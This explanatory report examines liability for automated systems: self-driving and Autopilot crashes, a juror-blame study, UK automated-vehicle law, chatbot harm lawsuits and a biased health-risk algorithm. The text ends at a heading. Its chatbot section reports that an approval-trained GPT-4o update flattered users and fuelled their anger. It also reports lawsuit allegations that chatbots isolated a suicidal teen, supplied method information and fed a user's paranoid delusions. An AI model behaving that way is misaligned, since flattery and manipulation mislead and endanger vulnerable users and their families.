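In March 2019 prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, announced that they found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

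The crash did hurt Uber's business. The company stopped road tests everywhere and closed its Arizona operation in May 2018. KQED reported that about 300 people lost their jobs in the closure, including backup drivers who had nothing to do with the crash. In December 2020, Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invest $400 million in Aurora. The unit had been losing money heavily, so the crash was probably only one reason for the deal.

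The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator like Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and an operator who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, the public focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

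Vasquez is a harder case than those operators, because she had more control. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving slowly along the road could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause. She broke a rule she knew, and she wouldn't have needed a warning from the software if she had been watching.

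An operator can be partly at fault and still be a crumple zone if she carries more of the blame than her share of the control would justify. Uber decided how the car would brake, how many people would sit in it and whether anyone would check on them, and prosecutors charged nobody for those decisions. They would have struggled to prove a crime because many engineers and managers each contributed a little. The case against Vasquez was easier because she was one person, she had a phone, and a video camera was pointed at her. Her conviction encourages other operators to watch the road but gives their employers little reason to pay for a second operator.

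### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, ran off the end of the road at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The collision killed her and severely injured him.

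Tesla usually blamed the driver in such cases. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame. *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought the car, accepted its terms or ignored its warnings, so Tesla could not tell the jury that they had brought the crash on themselves.

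Their lawyers argued that Tesla had overstated what Autopilot could do and had left out three safeguards: preventing drivers from switching Autopilot on in places like this junction (geofencing), using a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braking automatically for obstacles outside the car's lane. McGee testified that he felt Autopilot had "failed him". Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025) reported that the jury also saw recovered data in which Autopilot had plotted a path directly through the couple.

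In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages, which make up for the victims' losses, at $129 million. It also held Tesla alone liable for $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer and deter others. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) gives the combined award as $329 million, but Tesla owes less than that.

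| Type of damages | Jury's award | Tesla's part | McGee's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | $129 million | about $43 million | about $86 million |
| Punitive | $200 million | $200 million | none |
| Total | $329 million | about $243 million | about $86 million |

Florida uses proportionate liability, so the victims cannot collect McGee's $86 million share from Tesla. McGee had already settled with them separately for an undisclosed sum, and few drivers could pay that much. Under joint and several liability, Tesla would have had to pay the whole $129 million in compensation. Whether the victims receive more than a third of their assessed losses now depends mostly on the punitive award, the part of the verdict most likely to shrink on appeal.

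### Tesla's defence and the appeal

Tesla argues that McGee was entirely responsible. "Auto manufacturers do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers," its lawyers wrote when they asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict. McGee was looking for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the speed. Tesla could use the same defence in other cases. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla driver in Texas had fully pressed the accelerator before the car crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman.

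The override answers the complaint about automatic braking well, because a driver who presses the accelerator normally expects the car to respond. It answers the other two complaints less well. If Tesla had made Autopilot unavailable on that road, or if a camera had detected McGee looking down, he might never have felt safe enough to search for his phone. The dispute is therefore partly about what he would have done in a car that gave him less reason to relax, which neither the crash data nor the pedal position can show.

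Business groups supporting Tesla question whether the law required these safeguards. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they point out that Florida law judges a car by the technology of the year it was made. They argue that none of the three safeguards was standard in 2019, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane can make a car stop for nonexistent hazards and be hit from behind. They add that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving is dangerous.

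The point about false braking is serious, and Uber had used the same reasoning for its one-second delay. The argument from industry custom is less convincing. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. That year, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers confine such systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. These safeguards were uncommon in 2019, but Tesla knew about them.

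In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla took the case to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where its supporters filed briefs on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, more than seven years after the crash.

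Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. The attorney general of Florida, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the whole judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages that Tesla itself owes. That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. If the court applied the same ratio to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the $200 million punitive award would be within the limit. If it struck out the punitive damages, Tesla would owe $43 million.

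Tesla's supporters also argue that it did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury itself held the driver mainly responsible. On the other side, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* points to the judge's October 2025 decision to sanction Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. The company had denied that certain data from the crash existed, but an outside expert later retrieved them. Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit is troubling and shows how easily a manufacturer can keep the best evidence from its victims, but it proves little about whether the car's design in 2019 deserved punishment.

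A broader objection is that large verdicts will discourage safer technology. Fortune (2025) reported that carmakers fear massive liability if juries blame them even when drivers act recklessly. If the technology prevents more crashes than it causes, a manufacturer that withdraws it to avoid lawsuits could leave the public worse off. But the lawyers in *Benavides* asked for limits on where and how drivers could use Autopilot, not for Tesla to withdraw it, and those limits would cost a manufacturer far less than giving up the product. The objection is stronger against punitive damages, because a company cannot easily predict their size or include them in the price of a car.

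Tesla now settles many similar claims before trial. In September 2026 it settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, a driver who died when his Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" to be "plausibly misleading" and had cleared the case for a jury. The terms are confidential. Such settlements make the company pay something, usually sooner than a verdict would, but they leave other drivers and regulators without the evidence a trial would have made public.

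### When jurors blame the machine

The jury in Miami could not assign any fault to Autopilot itself, because a machine cannot be a defendant. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what people do with blame they would like to give to an AI system (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*). They recruited 199 people in the United States online and asked each to act as a juror in two of four invented cases. The cases concerned a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

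The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase they learned a legal rule for turning fault into damages, and a calculator showed them how much each party would pay.

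In the first phase, 36% of the participants who passed the comprehension checks blamed the AI itself in at least one case. Three of them initially divided the blame in the manuscript case the same way, but changed their answers in different ways once they could no longer blame the AI.

| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
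| First participant, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave all the AI's blame to the company that deployed it. The second kept the other parties' shares in roughly the same proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under the first division and $75,000 under the third.

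Nguyen and colleagues call this movement of blame to the victim or user "leakage". It occurred in 71 of 97 answers (73%) if the company should take over all the AI's blame, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if everyone's share should grow in proportion. The higher figure depends on a moral and legal judgment that companies should answer for their AI systems as employers answer for employees. It also counts the second participant, who only kept the remaining shares in proportion. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI from the list changes how people see the humans.

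Even the lower figure may include people who changed their minds for other reasons. Every participant lost the option of blaming the AI in the second phase, so the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. The participants also read short descriptions alone at home, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for days and then have to persuade one another.

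The results are harder still to apply to cars, because all four cases involved generative AI and victims who had some part in what happened. The victim whose data was deleted, for example, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Benavides Leon was only standing beside a parked car, so a jury would have found it hard to blame her at all. In a car case, blame is more likely to shift to the driver, who corresponds to the user in the experiment. Earlier research on cars does not show whether it would. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

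The third phase tested whether jurors would alter their findings to change who pays, and few did. Participants who learned of a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is half at fault, moved across the cut-off in only 10 of 258 answers. Nguyen and colleagues see little risk that jurors would invent fault to reach a rich defendant, so they propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves, as it did in 40 of the 97 answers on the broader measure.

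### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of this question before a crash happens. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The government can fine the company, order it to correct a problem or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime.

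The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. The user must still be fit to drive and must take over when the car signals them to and allows enough time. The user also remains responsible for duties unrelated to steering or braking, such as insuring the car.

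The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets a separate rule for compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the company responsible. This spares the victim a long legal fight with the manufacturer, which a large insurer has a better chance of winning. But if the insurer cannot prove its claim, it bears the cost and passes it on to other motorists through their premiums.

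Neither the Tempe crash nor the Key Largo crash would qualify for these protections, because neither car would count as self-driving. Uber's test car needed an operator to watch it constantly, and Autopilot needs an attentive driver. The person in the driver's seat would remain legally responsible in both cases. The Act does address one of the complaints against Tesla by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. It also requires a company that wants to sell a car whose owner can safely look away to accept responsibility for the driving.

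Most of this is not yet in operation. The 2018 insurance rule has been in force since April 2021, but the government had approved no vehicles under it by the time Parliament passed the new Act. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. It plans to have the full system, including the user's protection from prosecution, in place in the second half of 2027. Until then, a British driver who trusts a car's assistance system too much is in much the same legal position as McGee. The victims are better protected, however, because British drivers must carry unlimited insurance for injuries to other people.

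## Chatbots trained to please and the users who were harmed

A chatbot's developer has to decide what counts as a good answer, and one convenient measure is whether the user liked it. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added users' ratings to the training of one of its models. The version it released was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. No court has found that this version hurt anyone. Dozens of families and users have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies, the start-up behind the companion app Character.AI, blaming agreeable chatbots for suicides, delusions and, in a few cases, killings. By early December 2026 several of these cases had ended in confidential settlements, and none had reached a verdict.

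### How approval becomes part of the training objective

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then turns it into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers call these ratings reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

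User approval can enter training through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A developer collects the clicks and typically trains a second model to predict which answers people will like, then uses that prediction as one of the scores for training the chatbot. This can produce flattery even if nobody intends it. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, a rival developer, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken opinion over a correct one. A model trained on such preferences learns to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy.

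Whether training favors candor or flattery depends on how much weight approval gets. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval gets 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. If it gets half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer pulls ahead once approval gets more than about 43% of the weight, so a developer can keep measuring quality exactly as before and still train the model to flatter.

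The rating also comes too early to reflect most of the harm. The user rates the answer within seconds of reading it but may lose the money a year later, and the user's family never rates it. Unless the developer adds another signal that captures these losses, they are external costs that training does not account for.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory from earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published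 no experiment that separates the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the clicks.

OpenAI checked the model in four main ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skill and behaviour | Generally good | None of them measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to block the release | They looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users |
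| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | The trial relied largely on approval, which had also distorted the training |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions |

The user trial could not have been an independent check. If a model has learned in training to win approval, a test that measures approval will make that fault look like an improvement. Only the staff testers were in a position to notice it, and OpenAI overruled them, which it later called a mistake.

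OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company had set. Testing for this known risk would probably have cost little. The Learned Hand formula compares the price of a precaution with the harm it prevents, so it would count against OpenAI if a victim could prove that the update caused an injury.

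OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to announce subtle updates too.

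The correction was quick, probably partly because users were posting ChatGPT's absurd compliments online, which made the fault easy to see. When a model gradually draws one lonely person into a delusion, the evidence is in a private conversation that the company may not read until a lawyer requests it.

The April update cannot account for all the harm alleged in suits against OpenAI. Adam Raine, the teenager at the centre of the best-known suit, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update's release. His parents are suing over the earlier GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and restored after withdrawing the update. Seven suits filed in November 2025 also concern that launch. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI's account of the April update shows that its release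 process could miss sycophancy, but it is not an admission about the earlier model.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, including one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the app's designers made it manipulative, that its characters presented themselves as real people and as a lover, and that her son's mental health declined soon after he started using it. She later told a Senate committee that the memory of such chatbots captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

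The defendants relied mainly on free speech. According to AEI, they argued in their motion to dismiss that courts had consistently thrown out claims against media companies over harmful speech, even when the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. They also argued that a victory for Garcia would violate other users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, dismissing only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. She allowed the product liability claims only where they arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI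 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

At this point in a lawsuit, the judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Conway therefore decided that Garcia had a case to argue, not that the app was defective or had caused the death.

Goldman criticizes her ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that words strung together are speech by definition, whoever or whatever produced them, and that nobody can discuss a chat app's defects without discussing its output. The free-speech group FIRE objected that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

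Goldman is probably right that the words are speech, but that would not decide the case, because American law already allows damages for some speech, such as defamation. The line between design and content is easier to defend for some features than for others. A company can verify ages, limit session length or send an alert without choosing the words of any answer, but making a model less flattering means changing what it says. The free-speech defence is therefore strongest against the complaint that a developer trained its chatbot to please.

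Garcia also tried to hold Google liable for supplying much of the technology. She alleged that Google engineers had built the underlying model before the founders left, and that Google had provided computing services and helped integrate its models into the app. Conway let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Goldman warns that this could expose any developer to liability when its model goes into someone else's product, and that developers could then stop letting other companies build on their models. That would reduce competition, but a supplier that could never be held liable would have little reason to vet its customers.

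Neither question reached a jury. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as ABC 17 News reported. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) adds that the court documents did not give the terms and that judges still had to approve the settlements. The families avoided a trial and years of appeals. The public does not know how much they received, or whether Google, the start-up or an insurer paid it.

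### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon writing to it about suicide. After his death, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never stopped the conversations. In an amended complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on such conversations in the year before he died.

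OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it blames his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", as quoted by TechSpot. Under the terms of use, users had to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and they were not to rely on its output alone. OpenAI also says he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, PC Gamer reported.

The claim that nobody could have foreseen this use is the weakest part of the defence. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a description of its safety tests, which included checking how its models respond to questions about suicide. The argument based on the terms of use is not much stronger. A rule against discussing self-harm will be broken mainly by people in danger, and if they lost their legal protection by breaking it, the company would owe the least to the users most likely to be hurt. However,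 California courts can reduce an award by the victim's share of the fault, so Adam's family could still receive less if a jury partly blamed him.

Causation is a more serious problem for the family. American courts have often treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the death, unless the defendant had a special duty or could have foreseen the suicide. The chat logs record what Adam read but cannot show what he would have done without it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers say ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get around its filters.

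OpenAI can cite those referrals as evidence that a safeguard worked as designed, but the family can cite them as evidence that the company's software repeatedly detected danger and let the conversation continue. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That suggests a defect the company could have looked for earlier, since troubled users are likely to have long conversations.

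OpenAI also invokes the platform immunity in Section 230, which is a weak defence for a chatbot that generates its own replies. The law's two sponsors have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would put it outside product liability law and require the families to prove negligence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes how courts have split on similar questions. The European Union avoided this dispute by including software in its new product liability law, which also covers medically recognised psychological injury.

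*Raine* has not reached trial. In February 2026 a judge joined it with eleven other cases so that one court could handle them all, although the family opposed the move, and paused the cases until a trial judge was in place (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). Joining the cases means the parties don't have to fight over the same evidence twelve times, but the first family to sue now has to wait for the rest.

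### The suits that followed

*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that by July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over harm to ChatGPT users, and that lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 coordinated cases, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Nine state governments have also sued OpenAI, bringing the total to 42, not counting other cases in federal courts. The closest thing to a verdict is still the $6 million award in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, which was about social media.

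The claims now go beyond suicide. A Florida pastor suing OpenAI says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

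Some of the victims never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her, according to Fortune (2025). His estate has also sued, and a federal judge let that case proceed in April 2026 (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

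Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in April 2026. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, families filed further suits claiming that public relations executives had overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OpenAI disputes this (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

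OpenAI cannot argue that these bystanders broke its terms of use, but it can argue that it had no duty to protect them from someone else's crime. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it says that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a company owes a duty only when it knows of a threat, it has an incentive to monitor less to reduce its liability. A duty to monitor would remove that incentive, but it would expose every user's private conversations to more scrutiny.

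A court can also act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that the judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs. This remedy was fast and inexpensive, but it works only for someone who already knows about the danger.

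The states are following a different strategy. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

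A state that sues over misleading claims does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing for families to prove. But fines under consumer law usually go to the state, not to the families. The suits are also at an early stage. A federal judge returned Florida's case to state court only in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Kentucky brought a similar suit against Character Technologies in January.

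### How many people might be affected

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That would be about 630,000 of the 900 million weekly users it reported in early 2026.

This number is not a count of the people ChatGPT has harmed, because many people with these conditions would use a popular product whether or not it affected them. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so 900 million typical people would include roughly three million who do. ChatGPT may have made some of the 630,000 worse, made no difference to others and persuaded some to see a doctor. But the estimate leaves out other kinds of harm, such as bad medical advice, and anyone a user went on to hurt.

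When a condition is this rare, even a low error rate matters. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just 0.05% of healthy users, about 450,000 of the 630,000 would be mistakes. False flags also limit how a company can respond to a warning. Suppose that 630,000 users really were in crisis, and that a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would find 567,000 people in crisis and flag about nine million who were not. Showing all of them a helpline number would do little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do great harm.

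To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot. The closest attempt is a four-week trial of 981 people, which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and dependence. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

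### Whether users should bear the cost

Critics of the misuse defence argue that holding users responsible makes them bear the consequences of a design decision they had no part in. In the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI chose the reward signals and their weights, and it did not announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users could not have chosen to accept a risk that the company itself had not noticed. Sycophancy also weakens the judgment users need to protect themselves, because the chatbot tells them they are right. Matthew Bergman, who represents some of the families, accuses the companies of "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy before safety.

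The opposing argument is that adults are entitled to choose a warm and agreeable chatbot, and that many benefit from one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. Chatbots can also help people who are ill. In a trial at Dartmouth College, patients who used a therapy chatbot reported an average drop of 51% in depression symptoms. Such benefits could be lost if paying compensation drove companies out of the market. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who warns that strict liability could make society worse off by discouraging systems that do far more good than harm.

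Whether that would happen depends on how many deaths OpenAI would have to pay for, which nobody knows. At $5 million per death, 100 deaths would cost the company $500 million, or about 56 cents for each weekly user, and 10,000 deaths would cost $50 billion, or about $56 for each user. The company could absorb the first bill, but the second would lead it to change the product or its price. But if a chatbot had caused 10,000 deaths, it would be hard to argue that the families should bear the cost so that everyone else could use it cheaply.

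The benefits also do not depend on the choice that the families complain about. The Dartmouth team designed its chatbot for treatment and supervised its conversations. The protests over GPT-4o show that people valued the model, but they do not show whether it was good for them, because the plaintiffs describe attachment to it as the harm. The case for holding users responsible is strongest for adults who know the risks and deliberately work around a safeguard, and much weaker for children and people who are losing touch with reality.

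### Safeguards since the first suits

Both companies have added protections, often soon after a lawsuit or a public embarrassment.

| Date | Safeguard | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention resources | Garcia sues on the same day |
| May 2025 | OpenAI promises to test for sycophancy before each release | Users mock the GPT-4o update |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raine family sues a month earlier |
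| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Lawsuits, press reports, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating which users are minors | Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify in the Senate in September 2025 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Families sue over the model; OpenAI cites low use |

The dates suggest that outside pressure mattered, but not which kind, because lawsuits lead to news coverage, which attracts regulators. A company may also have been working on a feature long before announcing it. The clearest evidence concerns Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, because the company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the change. It did so before it had paid anything under a settlement, so the threat of liability and the publicity may have influenced it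 more than the eventual payment.

Most of these measures protect minors, although six of the seven people in the November 2025 suits were adults. Software that guesses ages will also mistake some adults for children, and those adults must then prove their age or accept a restricted chatbot.

Parental controls work only if parents know they need them. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when his son wrote about suicide. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, and his family thought he was safe.

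## Hiring and health-care software: the vendor or its customer

Employers, hospitals and insurers often buy the software they use to judge people. Someone may lose a job interview or a course of treatment because of software they did not choose and often do not know exists. If the judgment is wrong, the vendor can say its customer made the decision, and the customer can say it relied on the vendor.

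### A health-risk score that predicted cost

The best-documented case is a program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) did not name the vendor, but press reports identified it as Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth. The program used patients' past insurance claims, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the extra help, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile for it.

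The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but costs were a poor measure of need. Black patients' medical costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The program was trained to predict costs, so it rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

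In a simulation, the researchers gave places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the training objective caused much of the disparity.

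The vendor confirmed the bias in national data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. New York's regulators asked UnitedHealth to either show that the program did not discriminate or stop using it. Optum replied that the score was only one of several things hospitals should consider, along with the doctor's judgment.

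There is no public record of anyone compensating the patients. To win damages, a patient would have had to discover her score, then prove that a fairer one would have got her extra help and that the help would have improved her health. The vendor had chosen to predict cost, and the hospital used those predictions to ration care. The vendor could retrain the model, but the error was found using medical records that the hospital held.

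### *Mobley v. Workday*

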